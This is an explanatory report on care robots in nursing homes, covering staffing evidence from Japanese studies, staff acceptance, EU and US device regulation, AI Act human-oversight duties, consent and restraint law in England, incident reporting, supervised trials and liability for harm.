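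If a robot does the lifting, a carer working alone might notice 90% of problems, more than two carers who are both busy lifting. But she must be free to watch the patient, and she isn't if she has to look at the robot's screen during the lift. She also cannot hold a slipping patient and fetch help at the same time. One-carer transfers therefore make most sense for calm patients with few tubes whom the carer knows well. When a second carer attends, it helps to give that person one job, such as watching the patient's face and tubes.

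### The Japanese nursing home study

The best-known evidence on how robots affect staffing is a Japanese study that received press coverage when *Labour Economics* published it in January 2025. An earlier working paper, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), had already reported the main findings. The researchers surveyed nursing homes in early 2020 and early 2022 about their robots, staffing, wages, management and quality of care. They also asked how much of the transfer, mobility and communication work the robots did.

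Homes with more robots had slightly more staff, according to a summary the researchers wrote for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. A 10% increase in robots was associated with 0.24% more employees and about 0.3% more caregivers. The link was strongest for monitoring robots, such as bed sensors that alert staff when a resident gets up. The average home had 7.7 of these in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. Quitting fell as homes adopted more robots, especially among employees on flexible, often part-time contracts.

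Pressure sores and the use of restraints fell too. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a think tank's account of the research, reports a 26% drop in pressure sores, a 7% drop in night-time falls and 3% fewer full-time care workers. However, robots that help residents move about by themselves were associated with more falls.

A panel survey, which questions the same homes more than once, lets researchers follow changes over time and adjust for differences between homes. It cannot rule out that other changes made alongside the robots explain the results. A new manager might buy sensors, raise pay and tighten the turning schedule in the same year, and bed sores would fall even if the sensors did nothing. Hiring could also lead to robot use rather than result from it, since a home that has just hired more people has more time to set up robots.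 The researchers adjusted for the homes' characteristics and for COVID-19, but in their 2026 paper, written with Ellie Xi, they call the earlier results "correlational, not necessarily causal". They also note that the data came only from homes that chose to respond.

### What the subsidies add

For the 2026 paper, Eggleston and colleagues used older data, from 857 homes surveyed in 2017, to try to determine whether robots cause changes in staffing. Japan's prefectures differed in how many robots they planned to subsidise per nursing home, and this number should not depend on how well any one home is run. The researchers estimated how much the subsidy plans raised a home's chance of having a robot, then used only the variation in robot adoption explained by those plans to estimate the effect on staffing.

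Estimated this way, robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%, with all the growth among staff on flexible contracts. Homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to report problems retaining staff, although the plausible range is about 2 to 50 points. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a news account from the researchers' centre at Stanford, says the comparison let the researchers "confidently isolate" causal effects, but the paper itself is more cautious.

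The staffing figures need even more caution. The analysis uses logarithms of staff numbers, but the paper treats the coefficients as percentages, which understates large effects. The coefficient for care workers on flexible contracts is 1.062, which the paper describes as roughly a doubling. The correct multiple is *e*^1.062 = 2.89, or nearly three times as many workers. An average home with about 12 such workers would gain about 23 more.

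That is hard to believe, because most of the robots were monitors. Only 3.3% of the homes, or about 28, had a transfer robot that the carer does not wear, and the subsidy typically paid no more than 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. In a plain comparison with the same controls, homes with robots had about 4% more care workers than homes without, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers suggest that homes struggling to recruit may be more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in that comparison. Prefectures that backed robots may also have helped their nursing homes in ways the controls missed.

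A manager can't work out from either paper how many carers will be on duty. The 2026 paper counts people, not hours, so a home that replaces one 40-hour worker with two 16-hour workers gains a person but loses eight hours of care. Lee described the reduction in quitting in The Robot Report's *Robots in nursing homes can improve patient care, employee retention, finds study* (2025), but the same article reports less demand for experienced workers. If that is right, more people supervise the robots, but they have less experience and each spends fewer hours on the ward, so they need more training.

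### Work that the robots add

Other research suggests that staff numbers might also rise for a less welcome reason, which is that robots can add to the workload. *Retaining Healthcare Workers*, a systematic review, describes a study by Huang and colleagues of the time and energy staff spend keeping robots running as designed. Staff who reported more of this effort also reported more time pressure (β = 0.16) and more missed care. The association is weak, and staff on busy wards may find any machine more trouble, but missed care is a serious problem when the equipment is meant to save time.

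The same review also includes a favorable result. Chang and colleagues found that nurses who felt that robots let them concentrate on their main work were more satisfied with their jobs (*r* = 0.31), a correlation that accounts for about a tenth of the variation in satisfaction. The two results are compatible, since a delivery robot can save nurses some walking but still sometimes get stuck in a doorway and need their help.

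Citing earlier studies, Eggleston and colleagues also acknowledge that robots add work through technical problems, maintenance and the need for staff to mediate between residents and robots. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* reports that about half of the Japanese facilities that had introduced robotic care equipment did not seem to use it effectively.

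### What thirty nursing staff thought of a delivery robot

Nursing staff can like a robot without having supervised it under pressure. For *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (*JMIR Nursing*, April 2026), Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert had 30 people test a robot in a mock ward in Berlin. The group included nurses, nursing assistants and five people who had moved from nursing into related jobs. The robot, which was 175 cm tall and weighed 133 kg, delivered messages, small items and drinks at up to 1.4 km/h but did not handle patients. Participants worked in pairs, took turns as nurse and patient, and filled in a questionnaire at the end of a session of about 90 minutes.

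| Scale | Possible scores | Median | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 3–21 | 20 | 18–21 |
| Usefulness | 4–28 | 21 | 16–24 |
| Scepticism | 4–28 | 10.5 | 7–12 |
| Accessibility (affordable and easy to obtain) | 3–21 | 10 | 8–13 |
| Intention to use | 0–300 | 224.5 | 157–248 |

Participants who found the robot more useful were more willing to use it (a rank correlation of 0.74), and more sceptical participants were less willing (−0.52). The scores of the nine participants who had used robots before did not differ significantly from the others'. Friese and colleagues point out that volunteers may like technology more than most nurses do, and that a short laboratory session cannot predict long-term use. The scores also come from a project that had consulted nursing staff throughout the robot's development, so a care home that buys a robot off the shelf should not expect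 its staff to accept it as readily.

Some scepticism is worth keeping in staff who supervise the robot, although Friese and colleagues treat it as a barrier to address with training and clear information about risks. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively, so a manager who picks the carer most enthusiastic about the robot to supervise it may be choosing the one who checks it least. The Berlin participants did paperwork while the robot worked, as nurses would on a ward. A follow-up study could have the robot deliver the wrong drink during the paperwork and count how many participants notice.

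### Touch and conversation

People have long disputed whether robots take human contact away from patients or make more time for it, and both sides have some evidence. Lee and his co-authors argue that robots free time, having found that care workers shifted effort towards "human touch" tasks as robots took over more of the other work. Hospital nurses interviewed for *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* expected much the same, though they were describing hopes rather than experience. One said that a robot "can help reserve our brain power for more critical things".

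In research summarised by Eggleston and colleagues, many nursing staff welcomed robots for heavy or indirect work but worried about losing touch if robots took over bathing, feeding and companionship. Family carers surveyed in Hungary were also hesitant about robots doing intimate tasks. In *Nurses’ perspectives of taking care of patients with Coronavirus disease 2019*, nurses found robots that delivered food and medicine a great help because they reduced contact with infectious patients. One nurse felt guilty about seeing her patients less and made a point of talking to them when she came to take blood.

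The direct measurements concern conversation during care. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* tracked a carer's gaze in one nursing home to measure how long carer and resident communicated. Earlier work by the same group found that after long use of transfer equipment, carers spoke to residents more often and both smiled more. These studies are small and the group favours the equipment, but they counted words and smiles, while most of the dispute rests on weaker evidence.

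Monitoring robots may have the opposite effect. In a Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used them said the robots reduced the number of visits to residents' rooms. Skipping a visit may spare a sleeping resident a needless disturbance, but it may also mean that no carer notices he is breathing badly. The effect on contact probably depends on the machine, because a lift keeps the carer in the room with her hands free, while a sensor gives her a reason not to go in. A home that installs sensors can protect contact by scheduling some visits regardless of what the sensors show.

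Some patients want less touch. A man who hates the embarrassment of having a carer clean him after he uses the toilet may prefer a machine like the toileting unit in the Korean trial. The objections to intimate robots described above come from nurses and relatives, not patients, so the carer should ask the patient what he prefers, and ask again later. If he chooses the machine, someone still has to check his skin and talk to him at some other time of day.

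### A training and staffing routine

Training has to continue after the supplier's introductory session. Eggleston and colleagues cite research supporting sustained training led by coworkers, and staff turnover alone would make continued training necessary. The homes in their sample employed 42 care workers on average and had a hiring rate of about 16% a year, so a typical home would have about seven new workers to train annually. The intervals below are starting points and do not come from a trial.

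| Activity | How often | What the carer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Competence check | Before first use alone, then yearly; again after a long absence or a change to the robot | Complete a transfer with a weighted dummy, and say what the robot cannot sense and when to refuse it |
| Planted fault | Twice a year, unannounced | Find a loose strap or trapped tube before lifting the dummy |
| Power-loss drill | Every three months, including night staff | Bring the dummy down safely without power, then call for help |
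| Manual practice | Monthly | Do the same transfer with an ordinary hoist or sliding board and a colleague |

Manual practice should not include lifting patients bodily, because that would bring back the injuries the robot is there to prevent. Staff should know that some faults will be planted, and the trainer should use the results to change the routine, not to punish anyone. As with the planted mistakes for patients, a perfect score is weak evidence of reliability, because carers who find all of 30 planted faults could still plausibly miss up to one in ten.

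If each carer has one 45-minute check, four 15-minute drills and twelve 10-minute practices a year, a home with 20 carers will spend 75 hours a year on them, not counting planted faults or the trainer's time. The home should subtract these hours from the labour the robot is supposed to save.

A simple staffing minimum is one carer at each lifting robot in use, plus one more on the same floor who is free to come at once and who must not be supervising another lift or giving out medicine. Three carers can therefore run two lifts at a time, and a carer alone on a floor at night should not start a lift. A robot that only reminds patients or fetches things needs nobody beside it, and one carer can cover several such robots if she can still answer their calls within the time limits.

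A carer supervising the robotic lift should not do paperwork or take calls while it is moving. Difficult transfers should not be scheduled for the end of a shift if the patient's routine allows another time. Carers should be able to refuse to use the robot without asking a manager first, and the rota has to leave enough staff to do the transfer another way. The home should record each refusal and the reason for it. If hundreds of transfers pass without a refusal, the manager should ask carers whether they still feel able to refuse.

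## Approving a care robot and checking it after installation

The care home manager who plans staff rotas often also decides whether to buy the robot and, a year later, whether to keep it. In Europe and the United States, no outside body examines most patient lifts before they go on sale, so the home must do much of the safety assessment itself. The manager may not realise this and assume that a regulator has already judged the robot safe.

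### When a care robot counts as a medical device

In the EU, how a care robot is approved depends on what its maker says it is for. The Medical Device Regulation covers products meant to treat, monitor or prevent disease, or to compensate for an injury or disability. It sorts them by rising risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. *Practical issues and examples* (2021), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), puts patient hoists, hospital beds and stretchers in class I, under a fall-back rule for non-invasive devices that no stricter rule covers. The maker of an ordinary class I device declares that it meets the law without outside approval. Devices in higher classes need approval from a notified body, an independent assessor.

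A hoist that plans its own movements can fall under the same rule as one controlled by a hand-held button. A robot sold as treatment, such as one that exercises the legs of intensive care patients, is more likely to be in a higher class. The MDCG revised its guidance in April 2026, but NSF's *Revised MDCG classification and borderline guidance* (2026) describes the changes as mainly clarifications and notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

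A class I care robot with a built-in scale may need a notified body, because class I devices with a measuring function do. MDCG (2021) requires the maker's technical file to state the device's class and the reasons for it. A buyer can ask for that page, which should show whether the maker treated the scale as a measuring function.

In the United States, a lift's class depends on its power supply. The FDA's *Product Classification*, the US regulator's database, puts mains-powered lifts in class II, the middle of three classes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-AC-powered patient lift* puts hydraulic, battery and mechanical lifts in class I. Makers can normally sell both kinds without first notifying the FDA, though the database shows that mains-powered lifts must still meet the FDA's manufacturing quality rules. A maker can lose this exemption from notification by giving the lift a new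 purpose or by using a fundamentally different technology from lifts already on sale. A robot that recognises a body and chooses its own path might fall outside the exemption, so a buyer should ask whether the maker has checked with the FDA.

The Code of Federal Regulations has a separate entry, *Powered patient transfer device*, for a wheeled stretcher with a band that advances itself under the patient, and puts the device in class II. Able Innovations' ALTA sounds similar, but a hospital should ask the company which entry it uses for ALTA.

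| Machine | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hoist or lifting robot | Usually class I; the maker certifies it | Class II on mains power, class I otherwise; both normally exempt from notification |
| Lift with a scale | Class I, with a notified body if the scale counts as a measuring function | As for other lifts |
| Self-advancing transfer platform | Probably class I, like a stretcher | Class II if it matches the official description |
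| Medication dispenser | Depends on the purpose the maker claims | Class II if professionals set the schedule remotely and the device releases and logs the doses |
| Robot that only gives reminders | Usually not a medical device unless the maker claims a medical purpose | Generally little FDA oversight |

A dispenser and a reminder robot can therefore do nearly the same job under very different rules. A maker that calls its product a "companion" may avoid medical device law altogether, even if families buy it to manage insulin. If sales staff promise more than the written purpose covers, the home should go by the written purpose.

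### Which safety standards apply

Standards contain the detailed tests for brakes, forces and electrical faults that the law mostly leaves out. ISO 13482 sounds the most relevant by name, since its 2014 edition covers "personal care robots". DIN's *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body, shows that the next edition will cover "service robots" instead. In June 2026, ISO still listed that edition as a final draft awaiting approval and stated that it is not intended for medical applications. The 2024 draft, in ISO's *Robotics* (2024), also sets no requirements for transporting people. An ISO 13482 certificate can therefore be useful for a robot that fetches water, but it is weak evidence that a robot can lift patients safely.

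The newest standard for industrial robots excludes medical and healthcare robots (ISO, 2025). If a maker builds a care robot around a factory arm, the arm's certificate under that standard does not cover the robot's use in care.

For a lifting robot that is a medical device, the usual basis is IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. Its third edition was published in 2005 and amended in 2012 and 2020. ISO 10535, revised in 2021, covers hoists and their slings. A buyer should also look for EN 62366-1, the usability engineering standard, which covers whether people can operate the device without dangerous mistakes. The UK government's *Medical devices notice* (2026) lists EN 62366-1 with its 2020 amendment. Most of the errors in the Munich trial were incorrect uses of the robot, so a home may learn more from the usability file than from the electrical certificate.

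### The duty of human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lets the maker build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the institution using it, or do both. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
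- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override what it has done;
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

The last point suits a lifting robot well, because a stop button that left the patient hanging would not satisfy it.

The point on automation bias is weaker because it requires only awareness of the bias, not better checking. A maker could argue that a warning in the manual satisfies it, although warnings alone do little against complacency. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the makers of AI systems and the institutions using them. This division matters a great deal for a care home, because the maker chooses what the screen shows but the home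 sets the working hours of the carer watching it.

Nobody has settled how an inspector should check compliance with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a lift has a stop button, but would need an experiment to measure how often carers press it in time. A care home that deliberately introduces faults during staff training already runs a small version of that experiment, and the results are better evidence of effective oversight than a completed checklist.

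### Which robots fall under Article 14, and when

Many care robots fall outside Article 14 because they do not count as high-risk. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component, and the product also needs an outside assessment. MDCG (2025) applies this test to medical devices. Ordinary class I devices fail it, but class I devices with a measuring function and all devices in class IIa or above can meet it. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, quotes a lawyer who agrees that self-certified class I devices fail the test.

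Oddly, a robot that holds a paralysed man above the floor could be exempt from the oversight duty because the law classes it with wheelchairs. The duty could apply to the same robot if the maker added a scale that counted as a measuring function.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software used only for convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone. A program that checks whether the sling straps are fastened is a safety component, while one that stores a patient's favourite chair height would normally count as a convenience.

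The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, with different dates for different machines:

| Care robot | Does Article 14 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class I lift | No | None |
| Medical device that needs a notified body, with AI as the device or a safety component | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery outside device law, such as many delivery carts | Not directly; the Commission must add matching rules to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
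| Robot that infers emotions from a face or voice | Probably, as a use the Act lists separately | 2 December 2027 |

Machinery has its own row because the amendment moved it to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. Eurogip, a French occupational risk body, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the change frees machinery makers from the Act's technical duties. The replacement rules must give consistent protection, but the Commission has not yet brought them into force.

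In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying medical device law (European Parliament, 2025). According to *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, the proposal would end the direct high-risk duties for medical devices too, but let the Commission add rules later. If the proposal becomes law in that form, the 2028 date for medical devices will matter much less.

Even without that change, a maker that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. A home could therefore buy a newly built robot in 2031 whose design never had to satisfy Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may help public hospitals but not private homes.

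Any institution that uses an AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to help its staff understand the system, although the 2026 amendment clarified that the institution need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

A buyer can copy the five abilities in Article 14 into the purchase contract without waiting for the rest, and have the maker demonstrate each one on the ward, whatever the robot's class.

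### Consent and restraint in England

This product law does not cover whether a carer may put a particular patient in the robot. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs that for adults who cannot decide for themselves. Under the Act, staff assess capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. A woman with dementia may be unable to manage her money but able to say that she does not want a machine to turn her. Staff must give her practical help to understand the question and answer it before concluding that she cannot make that decision.

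If the patient lacks capacity, her daughter can consent for her only if the daughter holds a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare or the court has appointed her as a deputy with that power. If nobody holds such authority, the person providing the care may act in the patient's best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes and consulting those close to her where practicable. A general form agreeing to "assistive technology", signed on admission, does not replace valid consent or a best-interests decision. The record should name the machine and the task, and give a date to review the decision.

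Under the Act, a carer restrains a patient by using or threatening force to do something the patient resists, or by restricting his freedom of movement, whether or not he resists. If the patient lacks capacity, the carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to him, not just to save staff time, and the restraint must be in proportion to how likely and serious that harm is.

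A support that steadies a willing patient through a two-minute lift raises little concern about restraint. If a robot arm holds a confused woman on her side while she pushes against it, that is restraint, even though no person is touching her. Leaving a man in a tilted bed or a sling so that he cannot get up is also restraint, even if he looks calm. If the arrangements as a whole deprive someone of their liberty, the home needs separate legal authorisation.

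The test of necessity and proportion requires a judgement at the moment the patient resists. A bed that turns people on a timer at night cannot make that judgement, which is a strong reason to switch the timer off for anyone who fights being turned. Robots that adapt to resistance need particular care. A program trained to tighten its hold during simulated spasms, as AIREC's was, cannot distinguish a spasm from a refusal and would keep holding the patient in both cases.

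### What incident reports can show

The FDA keeps a public database of device problems called MAUDE, which a buyer can search by product code (FNG for mains-powered lifts). The agency has linked falls from patient lifts to head injuries, broken bones and deaths. Lift failures to look for include a sling strap that slips off its hook, torn fabric, a lift that tips over, a broken arm or fastening, and a motor that stops with the patient in the air. Dispenser failures include jams, silent alarms, lost connections and the release of the wrong compartment. Recalls are worth reading in full because a recall can mean a repair or a new warning label as well as the removal of a product.

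These reports help identify ways a machine can fail. If three hospitals describe the same type of hook coming open, the buyer should examine that hook closely. The reports cannot show how often a failure happens, because the database does not record how many lifts went well.

Suppose incident reports list 40 falls from an ordinary hoist over 2 million lifts, and 4 from a new robot over 20,000 lifts. The robot has a tenth as many reported falls but ten times the rate, with 20 per 100,000 lifts compared with the hoist's 2. If staff report every fall from the robot because it is new, but only one in ten from the familiar hoist, the two machines have the same actual fall rate.

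The number of entries can also understate the number of faults, because the FDA lists mains-powered lifts as eligible for summary reporting of malfunctions, which lets a maker put many similar faults into one report. Entries for a robotic lift sold under the same code appear among those for ordinary hoists, so the buyer has to search by maker and model as well.

A lifting robot can solve part of this problem by counting its own lifts. The maker should be willing to share the total number of lifts by all its robots in use, along with the number of injuries, drops and unplanned stops. If the maker collects this data but will not share the total, the buyer has reason to trust the maker less.

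### What to demand before buying

The acceptance review starts with paper. Besides the device class, the certificates and a reference from another user, the home should ask for the following:

| Evidence | What would be too weak |
|---|---|
| Tests with people of the weight, stiffness and frailty of the home's own patients | Healthy volunteers, or a light mannequin |
| Force on the patient during the task, and where it acts | A completion rate alone |
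| Lowering a full load with the power off, by one carer, in front of the buyer | A video, or a description in the manual |
| Injuries and faults, with the number of lifts or doses | "No reported incidents" |
| For a medication robot, errors that reached the patient | The share of compartments opened on time |
| What each software update changes, and the right to delay it | Automatic updates without notice |

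Few makers of new robots will have all of this evidence. A robot can still be considered if some is missing, but its trial should be longer and more restricted in who takes part.

### The supervised trial

The home should record at least a month of ordinary care before the robot arrives, using the same definitions it will use afterwards. Otherwise, people could interpret two skin injuries in the robot's first month as either a good or a bad result. Even with these records, the comparison is rough, because a ward that averages four such injuries a month will have two or fewer in about a quarter of months by chance alone.

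Trial lifts start with a weighted dummy, then move to patients who can feel pain, say "stop" and understand what they are agreeing to, and only then to patients who cannot. A second carer attends every trial lift with access to the manual release, even if the maker advertises a single operator. A medication robot can at first run in parallel with a carer. The robot announces and logs each dose while the carer works from the prescription and notes every disagreement. The robot's locks stay shut, so it cannot dispense a wrong dose. The tests of whether patients question the robot also belong in this period.

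| Measure | Count it per | Suspend use when |
|---|---|---|
| Falls and other injuries during a move | 1,000 moves | Anyone falls or is seriously hurt |
| New skin damage where the machine touches | 100 patient-weeks | One patient is hurt: stop for that patient. A second has damage in the same place: stop for all |
| Wrong or repeated doses | 1,000 doses | One reaches a patient because of the robot |
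| Missed doses | 1,000 doses | The rate stays above the earlier level for two weeks |
| Calls unanswered in time | 100 calls | An urgent call goes unanswered |
| Refusals by patients or staff | 100 planned uses | Refusals rise and nobody can explain why |

These limits are starting points, and a home with very frail patients may want stricter ones. The same record should include near misses, such as a strap found loose before a lift, because they show a hazard before anyone is hurt. The person counting incidents also needs to see the patients. If the robot has reduced visits to bedrooms, staff may find fewer falls and bruises because they are looking less often.

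Any carer should be able to suspend the robot immediately. Only a named person who has read the incident record and can say what has changed should be able to restart it, and preferably not the manager who argued for buying it. An ordinary hoist and enough staff to use it have to remain available throughout.

### Why 300 safe lifts prove less than they seem to

At the end of the trial, the maker may point to 300 lifts without an injury. That is good news, but it leaves room for quite a high risk. If each lift has the same chance *p* of causing an injury, and the lifts are independent, the chance of 300 without one is

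(1 − *p*)^300.

If a robot injures a patient in 1 of every 100 lifts on average (*p* = 0.01), its chance of completing all 300 lifts without an injury is 0.99^300, which is about 0.049, or 1 in 20. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff, so an injury-free trial of this size rules out only rates above about 1 in 100. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3 / *n* after *n* trials with no injury, which here is 3 / 300, or 1 in 100. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

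A home that does 40 transfers a day would complete 300 lifts in about a week. If the injury rate were at the upper limit, somebody there would be injured every two or three days. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 lifts without an injury, which would take the home just over two years. A single home cannot do enough lifts during a trial to show that injuries are that rare, so it also needs the maker's totals from other homes and measures that change sooner than the injury rate does.

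One injury in the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 60. It would be wrong to dismiss that injury as "user error" and count zero injuries, because future users can make mistakes too.

The rule also assumes that the lifts are similar to each other and to future lifts. If the 300 lifts were 50 each for six patients, they provide a lot of evidence about those six but little about a seventh. Suppose the robot is dangerous only for people with a certain body shape or stiffness. Up to about 39% of patients could then be unsuitable even if none of the six was injured, since at 39% the chance that all six would be suitable is still about 5% (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). After a software update that changes how the robot moves, the count of lifts has to restart from zero.

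### Who answers for harm

Responsibility for an injury often falls on more than one party. For example, a patient might fall from a robot whose light shows "straps fastened" when one is loose. The maker may be liable because the light was wrong. The care home may be liable too, if it skipped the inspection, ignored an earlier report or sent an untrained carer. If the carer saw the loose strap and lifted the patient anyway, she was careless, but in most legal systems her employer normally has to pay for carelessness in the course of her work. She may still have to answer to her employer and, if she is a nurse, to her professional regulator.

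A new EU product liability directive will make claims against makers easier. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but need not show that the maker was negligent. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The maker also remains responsible for defects caused by its own later updates.

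The robot's log will often be the deciding evidence after an incident, and the maker may be the only party able to read it. The purchase contract should therefore require the maker to preserve the log and give the home and the patient a readable copy. It should not make the carer at the bedside responsible for everything the robot does while she is "supervising". She can fairly be held responsible for what she could see and had time to stop, but not for a strap that slipped inside a closed hook half a second before the patient fell.
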